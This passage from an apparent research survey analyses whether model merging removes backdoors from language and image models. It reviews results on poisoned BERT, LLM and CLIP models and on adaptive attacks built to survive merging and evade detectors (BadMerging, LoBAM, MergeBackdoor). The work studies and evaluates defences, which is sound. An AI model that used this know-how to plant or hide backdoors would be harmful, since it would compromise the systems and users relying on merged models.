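Arora and colleagues then tried something closer to what a real defender would do. They took eight BERT sentiment models from Hugging Face without knowing the details of their training. Judging by their names, some had been trained on tweets or poems. Arora and colleagues merged each of the 28 possible pairs of these models with a backdoored SST-2 model.

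The ASR fell substantially compared with the backdoored model alone, and for BITE it came close to the clean-model baseline. This is some of the most useful evidence in the paper because the partner models weren't made in the same laboratory with the same settings. However, the paper shows the results only as a chart and doesn't give the clean accuracy of these merges, so a defender can't tell whether adding a model trained on poems made the film-review classifier worse.

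### Stronger backdoors and smaller merges

A 20% poisoning rate is high for an attacker who wants to avoid attention, but the defence worked about as well or better at lower rates. With swapped synonyms on SST-2, the six-model merge left an ASR of 26.8% at a poisoning rate of 1%, rising slowly to 32.0% at 20%. On QNLI the ASR stayed between 16.9% and 18.9% for rates up to 10%, then jumped to 31.5% at 20%. Rare words and inserted sentences showed similar jumps on QNLI, so the poisoning rate affected the defence somewhat more than Arora and colleagues suggest.

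The length of training made a larger difference. Arora and colleagues found an ASR of 67.3% after merging a backdoored model trained for nine passes with a clean one trained for three. An attacker chooses how long to train the backdoored model and could easily produce this mismatch.

They then tested six-model merges in which each model was trained for three, six or nine passes, trying a random 200 of the 729 possible combinations. The ASRs stayed fairly close to the clean-model baseline, so they concluded that the defence doesn't depend on training length. But for any one attack, only one combination gives the backdoored model nine passes and all five partners three, and the sample had only a 27% chance of including it. The test therefore shows that larger merges usually cope with uneven training, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who deliberately trains for longer than everyone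 else.

The choice of merging rule seemed to matter little in six-model merges. On SST-2, the average ASR was 23.1% with weight averaging, 23.5% with Fisher merging and 22.8% with TIES. The largest difference was on OLID, where the ASR was 47.2% with TIES and 53.3% with Fisher merging. TIES did worse than weight averaging when the other models came from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon.

Later work by some of the same researchers found a much larger difference in merges of two models. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) used RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, to compare weight averaging with a new defence that builds a model from whole components of different models. When they merged a model containing a rare-word backdoor with one clean model, the ASRs were:

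| Dataset | Weight averaging | TIES | Clean-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39.3 | 69.2 | 4.1 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 47.8 | 64.9 | 12.3 |
| AG News | 65.4 | 87.4 | 1.9 |

This is probably because TIES can keep a large weight change at full size when only the backdoored model made it, while weight averaging would halve it.

The results also depend heavily on the number of models merged. On AG News, the rare-word ASR was 1.0% after a six-model merge in the 2024 experiments, but 65.4% here after a merge with one clean partner. On SST-2, Li and colleagues found a rare-word ASR of 56.3% to 74.0% after merging two models with different backdoors, and 5.9% to 10.8% after merging three. They concluded that averaging typically needs three to six models to work well.

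The models must also have different backdoors. In one test, Li and colleagues merged four models, two with the rare-word backdoor and two with the inserted-sentence one. The rare-word ASR was 56.3%, the same as in a merge of just one model with each backdoor.

Averaging worked better on image models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and merging with just one clean model reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of four attacks to between 10.1% and 19.4%, compared with baselines of about 8% to 10%. But when they merged a model with a patch trigger and a model with a physical-object trigger, both attacks still had an ASR of 39.5%. Each attack had a lower ASR when its model was merged with a clean one, so the two backdoors may have reinforced each other in the way Pawlak and colleagues later described.

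### Larger models and models that write text

Arora and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-large and two language models with about seven billion weights each, Llama 2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned the last two with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. On SST-2, six-model merges lowered the rare-word ASR to 8.1% for RoBERTa, 7.0% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Mistral. The swapped-synonym ASR fell to between 20.7% and 22.1%. These results are slightly better than those for BERT, so averaging was no less effective on the larger models. The paper gives no clean-model baselines for these three models, so it's hard to say how much of each backdoor remained.

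All of these models classified text. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues also tested models trained to follow instructions, merging each backdoored model with just one clean model.

In the first test, a trigger phrase made the model give positive answers in tasks such as judging sentiment. Merging lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model. The second test used models from a 2023 contest in detecting backdoors, or "trojans". A trigger made these models write a particular harmful text, and merging lowered the ASR from 98.5% to 2.0%. In the third test, the backdoored model mentioned McDonald's in 3.4% of its answers, and the merged model did so in 0.2%. This result is weak evidence that merging removes backdoors, because the backdoor had little effect even before merging.

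The contest result is far better than a single clean partner achieved on SST-2. Perhaps a backdoor that must produce an exact string is easier to disrupt, since one wrong word can spoil it, while a backdoored classifier only has to choose the wrong label. *BadJudge* (2025) also tested merging on a language model that grades other models' answers. In one setting, merging reduced ASR to 0% without lowering clean accuracy.

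In the contest test, however, the merged model performed worse than the clean one. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, the clean model scored 61.8%, the merged one 55.5% and the backdoored one 50.0%. The merged model also scored between the other two on three further benchmarks.

Another appendix covers RIPPLEs, an attack that edits the weights of a base model so that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned such models on clean SST-2 data and merged them with their other backdoored models, and the attack no longer worked. But those other models came from the unedited base model, so they didn't contain the RIPPLEs backdoor. If every model in a merge had started from the same edited base, they would all have inherited the backdoor, and averaging would probably have preserved it.

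### What a defender would need

Arora and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Models to merge with that have the right architecture and task may be hard to find. The experiments dealt mainly with poisoned training data, so attacks that edit weights directly need more study. None of the merges combined models for different tasks, where other researchers have found that backdoors remain intact.

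*BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a different defence for language models, criticises both Fine-mixing and averaging for relying on models known to be clean. That is fair to Fine-mixing, which needs a clean base model, but less fair to averaging, since Arora and colleagues got good results by merging five backdoored models with no clean one. *BackFlush* also objects that neither method guarantees complete removal. Arora and colleagues largely agree, and they call for a theory that would include a way to work out how many models a defender should merge to stop a given attack.

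## Why do other studies find ordinary backdoors intact after a merge?

Arora and colleagues tested only single-task merges of language models. Three other groups merged CLIP image classifiers, mostly starting from the same base model, and got very different results.

Zhang and colleagues merged a backdoored model for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, with five clean models for other tasks. They tried four existing attacks that put a small patch on the image. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-100, in percent.

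| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| LabelConsistent | 89.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 28.3 |

Dynamic Backdoor exceeded the 20% limit given in their introduction, but merging clearly disabled most of these attacks. Pawlak and colleagues found even lower ASRs for BadNets. When they merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones for the same task, the ASR was 0.2% on CIFAR-100. In a multi-task merge of six models, it was 2.0%.

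Yang and colleagues merged two backdoored models with four clean ones, each trained for a different task. One backdoored model sorted aerial photographs from RESISC45 into 45 classes, and the other classified satellite images from EuroSAT by land use. After weight averaging, the ASR was 86% on RESISC45 and 100% on EuroSAT. They called the backdoors' survival "backdoor succession".

### How much the merging rule mattered

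Yang and colleagues repeated the merge with several rules. In another merge, they raised the number of backdoored models to four by adding backdoors to the models for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Stanford Cars (makes of car). The other two models, for SVHN (house numbers) and DTD (textures), stayed clean. The table gives ASR in percent, with the average accuracy on ordinary images in the last column.

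| Merging rule | RESISC45, two backdoored models | EuroSAT, two backdoored models | Average over the attacked tasks, four backdoored models | Clean accuracy, two backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 86.2 | 100 | 75.5 | 71.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 85.7 | 100 | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| TIES | 98.8 | 100 | 92.4 | 74.6 |
| AdaMerging, one coefficient per model | 99.0 | 100 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
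| RegMean | 58.9 | 97.0 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
| Fisher merging | 24.5 | 94.6 | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| AdaMerging, one coefficient per layer | 54.9 | 91.5 | 41.6 | 85.5 |
| Separate clean models | 42.1 | 24.4 | 22.4 | 91.2 |

Layer-wise AdaMerging gave the best combination of accuracy and safety. With four backdoored models, it lowered the ASR on MNIST and Cars to about the clean-model baseline, but the ASR on EuroSAT stayed at 92.3%. On a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, it lowered the ASR on RESISC45 to 2.0%, against a baseline of 2.3%, while weight averaging left it at 59.9%.

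Perhaps the layer-wise version of AdaMerging happens to shrink the layers that hold most of the backdoor, though it isn't designed to find backdoors. A single coefficient per model can't shrink those layers without shrinking the useful skill as well. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Fisher merging was less dependable. It did very well on RESISC45. But when only the MNIST and Cars models had backdoors, the average ASR on those tasks was 71.5% after Fisher merging, compared with 59.5% after weight averaging and 10.4% after layer-wise AdaMerging. TIES preserved backdoors better than weight averaging did, as Li and colleagues also found in their merges of two language models.

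### Spread to tasks with clean models

The merge with two backdoored models also made the attack more successful on SVHN, although the SVHN model was clean. On its own, that model gave the attacker's answer on 36% of triggered images. After weight averaging, the merged model did so on 73%. Yang and colleagues called this backdoor transfer, which differs from the transfer between backdoor vectors that Pawlak and colleagues measured.

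Yang and colleagues suggest that a task vector has one part that is useful for many tasks and another that is useful only for its own task. If the backdoor is in the general part, merging passes it on to other tasks. This is plausible, but merging itself could also have caused the rise on SVHN, because it can make a model easier to fool even when none of the merged models has a backdoor.

Comparing their runs helps separate these possibilities. The next table shows the ASR (%) after weight averaging, depending on which of the six models had backdoors. Bold marks the tasks whose own model had a backdoor.

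| Models with backdoors | MNIST | Cars | RESISC45 | EuroSAT | SVHN | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate models, no merge) | 20.8 | 2.4 | 42.1 | 24.4 | 36.2 | 22.8 |
| DTD | 36.8 | 1.3 | 18.3 | 83.6 | 72.0 | **72.4** |
| SVHN, DTD | 60.9 | 1.2 | 18.6 | 83.5 | **92.9** | **73.6** |
| RESISC45, EuroSAT | 36.1 | 1.4 | **86.2** | **100** | 73.2 | 26.1 |
| MNIST, Cars | **68.5** | **50.5** | 15.7 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 23.6 |
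| MNIST, Cars, RESISC45, EuroSAT | **68.2** | **53.8** | **80.2** | **100** | 89.1 | 22.0 |

EuroSAT's ASR was between 83% and 86% in every merge where its own model was clean, whichever other models had backdoors. SVHN's ASR reached 72% when the only backdoored model was for textures, and 73% when the two backdoored models were for aerial and satellite images. If particular backdoors were causing these rises, the figures should have varied more. A merge of six clean models might well have given similar results, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

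The loss of accuracy also suggests that merging itself made the model more susceptible to the trigger. In the merge with backdoored RESISC45 and EuroSAT models, weight averaging reduced SVHN accuracy from 96% to 66%, and the ASR was 73%. With TIES, accuracy was 85% and the ASR was 50%. With layer-wise AdaMerging, accuracy was 92% and the ASR was 38%, close to the clean model's 36%. Across the seven merge rules, higher SVHN accuracy went with a lower ASR, with only small exceptions.

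There is better evidence of real spread between the two digit tasks, MNIST and SVHN. Two merges both included a backdoored DTD model and differed only in whether the SVHN model was also backdoored. Adding the SVHN backdoor raised the ASR on MNIST from 37% to 61%, although the MNIST model was clean in both merges. The ASR on Cars, RESISC45 and EuroSAT barely changed. In the other direction, the ASR on SVHN was about 16 points higher in merges where the MNIST and Cars models had backdoors. The Cars backdoor could have contributed to that rise, but a link between the two digit tasks seems more likely.

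This comparison also shows where the high ASR came from a surviving backdoor. On RESISC45, the ASR was at least 80% when the RESISC45 model in the merge had a backdoor and below 19% when it was clean. The gaps on Cars and DTD were similarly large. On EuroSAT, the backdoor raised the ASR by only about 15 points, to 100%, because the trigger worked on most images even when the EuroSAT model was clean.

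### Injected and inherent triggers

Dilution does not explain a trigger that works without a backdoored model. Pawlak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger. An injected trigger is an arbitrary pattern, such as a white square, that works only because someone trained a model to respond to it. An inherent trigger is a pattern that the attacker has optimised against the base model to exploit a weakness already there. Every model fine-tuned from that base may share the weakness to some extent.

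To show the difference, Pawlak and colleagues merged only clean models and tested both kinds of trigger. The injected triggers had no effect, but the inherent triggers still worked. The inherent triggers weakened as the number of models grew in single-task merges, but not in multi-task merges. Pawlak and colleagues attribute the multi-task result to how little models for different tasks interfere with one another.

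Zhang and colleagues found that merging can even make an inherent trigger stronger. They optimised a patch against the base model, but left out the step that trains the attacker's CIFAR-100 model to respond to it. The patch succeeded on only 0.45% of images with the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 model. After merging, it succeeded on 18% with task arithmetic and 52% with TIES. Fine-tuning apparently hid the weakness, and merging partly exposed it again by moving the weights back towards the base model. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the difference between merge rules to TIES and RegMean producing models closer to the base.

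The same thing may have happened on SVHN and EuroSAT. Those experiments used TrojViT, an attack designed for vision transformers that optimises its trigger patches instead of using a fixed pattern. Its triggers worked even on some clean models. A clean RESISC45 model gave the attacker's answer on 42% of triggered images, although it had 45 classes and classified 95% of ordinary images correctly. The clean SVHN model's ASR was also identical in all the runs, which suggests that Yang and colleagues used one fixed trigger for SVHN, whichever other models had backdoors. If so, in the runs with a clean SVHN model, no model in the merge had learned that trigger.

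Inherent triggers don't rule out that one backdoor really can strengthen another, because different attacks can change a model's weights in similar ways. Pawlak and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.50 to 0.67, depending on the dataset, between backdoor vectors from BadNets and those from an attack that uses inherent triggers. Two BadNets vectors were less similar to each other. They take this as a sign that many backdoors share some structure. That might help explain how a backdoor for house numbers could strengthen a trigger for handwritten digits, but they measured these similarities within one task at a time.

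### Triggers that disturb other tasks

Zhu and colleagues measured spread differently while testing a defence called LFPM. In their main experiment, the attacker supplied a CIFAR-100 model, and the trigger was meant to make the merged model misclassify cars. They put that trigger on images from the other five tasks and counted how often the model's answer changed. On average, the trigger changed 55.6% of the separate models' answers before merging and 69.6% of the merged model's answers after merging with task arithmetic.

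This isn't an ordinary ASR, which counts only the attacker's chosen answer. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer for an image $x$, and $x_b$ is the same image with the trigger, Zhu and colleagues measured the probability that

$$f(x) \neq f(x_b)$$

The measure counts any change in an answer, even from one wrong answer to another. It therefore shows that a trigger disturbs other tasks, but not that the attacker can control the answers on those tasks.

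The five tasks include CIFAR-100, whose model contained the backdoor. The average for the other four, whose models were clean, rose from 44.8% to 69.8%, a much larger increase than in the headline figures. The largest increase was on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, where the share of changed answers rose from 49.5% to 91.6%. With a different set of tasks, the five-task average rose from 32.3% to 88.1%.

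However, Zhu and colleagues used attacks designed to survive merging, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary backdoors. The trigger also affected clean models even before merging. Merging had reduced accuracy on traffic signs from 94% to 43%, so many of the merged model's answers were probably easy to change. Comparing separate models with one backdoored merge can't show how much of the increase came from the backdoor rather than the merge.

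### Which differences explain the conflict?

The studies still conflict on RESISC45, Cars and DTD, where a backdoor in the task's own model clearly made a difference. The number of backdoored models doesn't seem to explain the conflict, although Yang and colleagues mostly merged more of them than the other groups did. When only their DTD model had a backdoor, its ASR after weight averaging was still 72%, against a clean-model baseline of 23%. Adding a second backdoored model, for SVHN, raised the ASR on DTD by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues also used one backdoored model in six, but the ASR for BadNets fell to 5% or less.

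The merging coefficient doesn't explain the conflict either. With six models, weight averaging multiplies each task vector by about 0.17. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.3 for task arithmetic, which should have preserved more of the backdoor, yet they found much lower attack success rates.

The coefficient may still matter for a given backdoor. In the merge where only the DTD model had a backdoor, task arithmetic left an ASR of 88% on DTD, compared with 72% for weight averaging. But in most of the other merges by Yang and colleagues, the two rules gave nearly identical accuracy and ASR on every task. Such similar results are hard to reconcile with the coefficients of 0.3 and 0.17 that they describe, so those merges are a poor test of the coefficient's effect.

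Differences between the merged models' tasks are not enough to explain why backdoors survive either, because BadNets also failed in multi-task merges by Zhang and colleagues and by Pawlak and colleagues. Overlap between tasks probably helps a backdoor spread, as with the two sets of digits, but the DTD backdoor survived even though none of the other five tasks involved textures.

The type of attack is the explanation that best fits the results. Yang and colleagues chose TrojViT over older attacks such as BadNets partly because the older attacks had failed in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Even in that comparison, the two attacks with optimised triggers, TrojanNN and Dynamic Backdoor, survived better than the two with fixed triggers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Dynamic Backdoor's trigger may have some effect even when the merge contains nothing of the backdoored model.

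TrojViT also differed from the older attacks in the size of its trigger, which usually consisted of nine patches of 16 by 16 pixels. These covered about 4.6% of the image at CLIP's usual input size, compared with about 1% for the triggers used by the other two groups. TrojViT also reduced clean accuracy more, from 78.7% to 61.5% on DTD and from 95.3% to 89.0% on RESISC45. Losses that large suggest extensive changes to the weights, and a larger backdoor vector can withstand more dilution. The losses could also expose the attacker, and a collector who compared several DTD models would have little reason to choose this one.

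These explanations are inferences from separate experiments. None of the four studies tested BadNets and TrojViT in the same merge with triggers of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of TrojViT's survival came from optimising the trigger, making it larger or changing the model more aggressively.

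## What happens when the attacker expects the model to be merged?

Most of the backdoors in the earlier experiments came from attacks on single models, and the attackers had no reason to think about merging. An adaptive attacker designs the backdoor knowing that someone will merge the model, or knowing which defence the defender will use. Researchers have built several such attacks, and the results show which assumptions about merging a defender can't rely on.

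### Backdoors that survive a small coefficient

Ordinary backdoors fade in a merge largely because the merging coefficient shrinks the backdoor vector. Zhang and colleagues designed the BadMerging attack to work at any coefficient between 0 and 1. The attacker contributes one model and doesn't know the other models, their tasks or the merging rule. BadMerging pairs a backdoored model with an inherent trigger, which has some effect even when the merge keeps very little of the attacker's model.

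Zhang and colleagues merged a backdoored CIFAR-100 model with five clean models for other tasks. In one test, the attacker targeted CIFAR-100 itself. In another, the attacker targeted Stanford Cars, a task whose model came from someone else, using a trigger meant to make the merged model label any car an "Acura RL". This attack required only the class name and five photographs of an Acura RL.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The "trigger alone" columns give the ASR for the same kind of trigger when the CIFAR-100 model in the merge had no backdoor.

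| Merging rule | CIFAR-100, with backdoor | CIFAR-100, trigger alone | Cars, with backdoor | Cars, trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 98.1 | 18.2 | 96.3 | 48.4 |
| TIES | 99.3 | 52.3 | 90.3 | 54.5 |
| RegMean | 96.7 | 42.2 | 89.2 | 57.5 |
| AdaMerging | 99.5 | 23.2 | 95.0 | 37.2 |

The paper's claim of more than 90% ASR therefore holds in all but one of these cases. The attack also worked on the other four clean contributors' tasks, with ASRs between 92.9% and nearly 100%. With task arithmetic, the merged model's average accuracy on ordinary images was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for an entirely clean merge, so a collector would not have noticed the attack from the model's accuracy.

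The "trigger alone" columns are a kind of clean-model baseline, and they are high on Cars. About half of the attack's success there came from a weakness the merged model would have had anyway. The backdoored model added 32 to 58 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the trigger on a merge that left out the CIFAR-100 model. CLIP can still classify CIFAR-100 images without fine-tuning, though less accurately. With task arithmetic, the trigger succeeded on 96.4% of these images, compared with 18.2% when the merge included a clean CIFAR-100 model. After discarding a suspect model, the collector therefore needs to add a clean replacement or stop using the merged model for the discarded model's task.

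Adding models for other tasks helped only a little. As the merge grew from two models to eight, the ASR fell from 100% to 92.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 97.2% to 93.8% on Cars. The larger ViT-L/14 model was somewhat more resistant, with ASRs of 79% to 88% on Cars, but the ASR on CIFAR-100 was still at least 94.5%.

BadMerging required full fine-tuning, which takes a lot of compute for large models, so fewer attackers may be able to use it. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested it with an attacker who had only enough compute for LoRA, and it became much weaker. On ViT-L/14 with task arithmetic, its ASR fell from 98.6% to between 47% and 59% on the attacker's own task, and from 98.3% to between 30% and 42% on another contributor's task. The LoRA models had also moved much less from the base model, so the merge probably had a smaller backdoor vector to dilute.

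Their own attack, LoBAM, removed most of this protection. The attacker controls how large the backdoor vector is before the merge shrinks it, and LoBAM exploits this. In three sets of six tasks, its attack success rate was between 95% and 100% with weight averaging, task arithmetic and TIES.

AdaMerging did better, limiting LoBAM's ASR to between 71% and 90%. But this advantage disappeared when the clean contributors also used LoRA, and in separate tests on smaller CLIP models, with ASR at least 97% in both cases. A defender therefore can't rely on either a learned coefficient or a small fixed one to suppress a backdoor.

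### Can nine clean models outvote one bad one?

A single-task merge should be harder to attack than a multi-task one, because the clean models have learned the attacker's task too. Pawlak and colleagues compared the two by merging one BadMerging model for CIFAR-100 with five clean models, using a coefficient of 0.2 each time. The ASR was 99.9% when the clean models were for other tasks and 34.9% when they were for CIFAR-100. Both merges kept the same share of the backdoor vector, so the difference must come from what the clean models had learned.

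An attacker who expects the model to be averaged with clean ones can still succeed by making the backdoor strong enough. Averaging gives every model the same weight, but a model with a larger margin has more effect on the result. Suppose that on some triggered input, the correct label scores 4 points higher than the attacker's in each of nine clean models, and the attacker's label scores 40 points higher in one backdoored model. The attacker's label would then win by an average of (40 − 36) / 10 = 0.4 points.

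Pawlak and colleagues did this with what they call a sparse backdoor vector, which combines several versions of a backdoor into one. The attacker still contributes only one model. The table shows the average ASR, in percent, for the original and strengthened attacks in single-task merges. ImageNet100 is a set of photographs in a hundred classes.

| Attack and merge | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, strengthened | ImageNet100, original | ImageNet100, strengthened |
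|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, 1 model in 10 | 27.3 | 97.2 | 84.0 | 99.99 |
| BadMerging, 1 in 6 | 34.9 | 100 | 97.0 | 100 |
| BadNets, 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 29.5 |
| BadNets, 1 in 6 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.4 | 100 |
| BadMerging, 1 in 10, larger CLIP model | 0.1 | 32.2 | 0.3 | 94.1 |

In the first row, the backdoor still worked after the compromised model was merged with nine clean ones, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 0.1 points of an all-clean merge. With TIES instead of task arithmetic, the strengthened attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on both datasets.

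The BadNets results are perhaps more worrying, because BadNets relies on an injected trigger and merging had almost completely removed it in earlier tests. The strengthened version succeeded every time in six-model merges and usually failed in ten-model merges. The six-model merges used a coefficient of 0.2 and the ten-model merges 0.1, so halving what remained of the backdoor vector was enough to turn complete success into frequent failure. The change is sudden, as we would expect from the margin example, so a defender could be just on the wrong side of the threshold without knowing it.

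Larger models offered some resistance. On ViT-L/14, the original BadMerging attack had almost no effect in single-task merges, and the strengthened version succeeded on only about a third of CIFAR-100 images. Pawlak and colleagues suspect this is because of the trigger's size relative to the small image patches that ViT-L/14 processes. If so, the resistance may not extend to other large models. On ConvNeXt, a different image architecture, the strengthened attacks succeeded at least 99.5% of the time.

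The two groups disagree about how well the original BadMerging attack survives a single-task merge. Zhang and colleagues reported that its attack success rate stayed above 90% as they added more models for the same task, while Pawlak and colleagues measured 27.3% on CIFAR-100. Pawlak and colleagues averaged over five target classes, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and may also have prepared the attack differently. The lower figure suggests that some of the attack's reported strength depended on the setting, but this is less reassuring because the attack can be strengthened.

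Arora and colleagues removed backdoors from text classifiers by averaging a handful of models, which they called a "free lunch". Pawlak and colleagues say their results change how that idea should be viewed, because an attacker can prepare for the merge. They experimented only on image classifiers, and the earlier measurements still stand for the backdoors that Arora and colleagues tested. But a defender who doesn't know the attacker can't assume that the backdoor is one that averaging easily removes. Averaging is still an easy way to weaken backdoors whose makers didn't plan for it, such as those that spread by accident through a poisoned public dataset, but using many clean models doesn't guarantee protection against a deliberate attacker.

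Dilution can still limit an adaptive attack, though with a drawback. In *BadTV*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built task vectors whose backdoors work whether a user adds or subtracts them, and tested them on image classifiers and on language models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The attack was highly effective when the image classifier contained one other task. With seven other tasks, the attack success rate fell substantially in most of their tests.

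Hsu and colleagues argue that this is not a practical defence. Combining more than four tasks at a high coefficient badly damaged accuracy even without an attack, and lowering the coefficient to 0.2 weakened both the backdoor and the useful skill. However, these tests differ from the method of Arora and colleagues, although Hsu and colleagues say the two match exactly. Arora and colleagues merged models for the same task, so the skill survived, whereas the BadTV tests added models for different tasks.

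### Components that pass inspection

If merging can't be trusted to remove a backdoor, a defender might try to find the bad model before merging it. Accuracy on ordinary inputs won't reveal it, but some tools are built to detect backdoors. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them against BadMerging, using both the attacker's model alone and the merged model.

Neither Neural Cleanse nor MM-BD detected any of the backdoored models, before or after merging. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and checks whether one class stands out. It reports a backdoor if its anomaly score exceeds 2, but the backdoored models scored between 0.89 and 1.78, and clean ones between 0.89 and 1.48. MM-BD looks for classes to which a model can assign unusually large margins, and reports a backdoor if its p-value is below 0.05. The lowest p-value for any backdoored model was 0.34.

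Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that seem unimportant for ordinary inputs. They stopped when accuracy on the attacked task fell below 50%. By then the ASR had dropped by about 11 points in the merged CIFAR-100 test and by no more than one point in the other three.

The fourth defence, Scale-Up, tries to reject triggered inputs while the model is in use, without changing the model. With a threshold that would wrongly reject 10% of clean images, it missed between 27% and 61% of triggered ones. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure. It stopped more than half of the triggered images on average, but few people would accept having one clean image in ten rejected for such incomplete protection.

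Zhang and colleagues did not run the detectors on a CLIP model with an ordinary backdoor, such as BadNets, so their results don't show whether BadMerging is unusually well hidden or the detectors work badly on CLIP. Hsu and colleagues suggest that CLIP is part of the problem, because many detectors are designed for the scores of a conventional classifier. None of the six detectors in their main comparison, which included Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, found the BadTV backdoor either.

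A defender could also look for a model whose weights have moved unusually far from the base. Yin and colleagues considered this check and found that a LoBAM model could be closer to the base than a typical clean model, at a distance of 35 compared with 62. But the clean models had been fully fine-tuned. Ordinary LoRA models in the same paper, although backdoored, had distances of only 4 to 9, so a model at 35 might well stand out if everyone in a merge had used LoRA. Yin and colleagues tested the attack in that situation and reported ASRs of at least 98%, but they gave no distances for the clean LoRA models, so it's unclear how well the check would work.

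The weights of 60 clean models and 20 LoBAM models also showed no separation when plotted with t-SNE, a technique that compresses many numbers into a few dimensions. This is fairly weak evidence of concealment, because a method designed to detect a specific difference can succeed where a general-purpose plot shows nothing.

All of these tests assume that the attacker's model already contains a working backdoor. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, MergeBackdoor, that breaks this assumption by producing models that seem harmless individually but form a backdoored model when merged. Before merging, each model's ASR was no better than random guessing. The merged model's ASR was nearly 100%. The experiments covered image classifiers, BERT and large language models, using 12 datasets in total, and even the best-informed detectors tested found nothing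 unusual in the separate models.

Here the merge creates the working backdoor, although defenders usually hope merging will weaken one. Even an inspector who knew the trigger could test each component and see no attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that security checks must cover the whole merging process.

A defender would have to inspect the finished merge as well as its components, and repeat the inspection after adding a model. Checking every possible combination in advance would soon become unmanageable, because ten models can form 1,013 different merges of two or more models, even before considering different coefficients. It's more realistic to check only the merge that will be used. But that check can still miss the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse and MM-BD did on merged models backdoored with BadMerging.

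None of the tools that Zhang and colleagues tried was made for merging. Later defences look for suspicious weight updates or try to cancel them. BadMerging and LoBAM have become standard tests for these defences. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used them to represent attackers with large and small computing budgets.

### What the attacker still needs

Keeping the other models secret would have done little to stop BadMerging, because the attack works almost as well without access to them. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the clean models' task vectors, the attack success rate rose only from 98.1% to 100% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.3% to 97.9% on Cars.

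The attacker does need to know the base model. Pawlak and colleagues regard access to its weights as the main vulnerability in merging, because it lets an attacker search for inherent triggers. Defenders would find it hard to prevent this access, because contributors need a common base and the popular ones are public. A private group of companies could restrict access to its base, but a dishonest member would still have it.

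The attacker must also get their model into the merge. A collector who downloads models from a public platform is likely to choose an accurate one, and BadMerging leaves accuracy almost unchanged. The attacker would find it harder to get in if collectors chose contributors by criteria that are difficult to fake, such as a known identity and a record of how they trained the model. These checks wouldn't catch a trustworthy contributor who had unknowingly used poisoned data, but that person is unlikely to have built a backdoor to survive merging.

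An attack on somebody else's task can work only if that task includes the attacker's chosen class. The attacker can't be sure of this in advance, although choosing a common class such as "stop sign" improves the odds. Zhang and colleagues found that the backdoor in one model worked on five tasks containing the same target class, with an ASR above 95% on each.

MergeBackdoor also requires the defender to merge components that the attacker prepared to work together. A defender who picked five models at random from a pool of twenty would have a 25% chance of including one particular model, but only about a 5% chance of including two particular models. Real defenders don't choose at random, and an attacker could improve those odds by offering the most accurate model for each of two popular tasks. Taking at most one model from each contributor would make this harder, provided that the attacker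 can't open a second account.

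## Can merging in a purpose-built clean model purify a backdoored one?

To dilute a backdoor by merging, a defender needs other models with the same base and task, and for a specialised task there may be none to download. Some researchers have therefore made the partner model themselves. One approach is to train a clean model on a small amount of trusted data. Another needs no data and creates the partner by removing the neurons that seem to hold the backdoor from a copy of the suspect model.

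### Lethe: train a small clean model, then merge it in

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, consider a customer who has a trusted base model and clean training data but too little computing power to fine-tune on all the data. The customer pays a company to do the fine-tuning, and the company returns a model that may have a backdoor. The customer can still fine-tune on about a tenth of the data.

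The customer does this with LoRA and adds the resulting weights to the base model. This gives a clean model with the same architecture as the suspect one, so the two can be merged. The simplest merge is a linear combination:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

Here $t$ is the clean model's share, and the merge keeps $1-t$ of the backdoor vector. Setting $t = 1/2$ gives ordinary weight averaging, while $t = 1$ discards the suspect model entirely.

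By default, Lethe uses spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. If $\phi$ is the angle between the two sets of weights, then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin(t\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sin((1-t)\phi)}{\sin\phi}\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

When $\phi$ is small, the two fractions are close to $t$ and $1-t$. Fine-tuning usually changes a large model's weights only slightly, so the weight vectors of two models fine-tuned from the same base point in nearly the same direction, and SLERP should give almost the same result as the linear merge. Chen and colleagues also tried TIES and "passthrough", which takes some whole layers from one model and the rest from the other.

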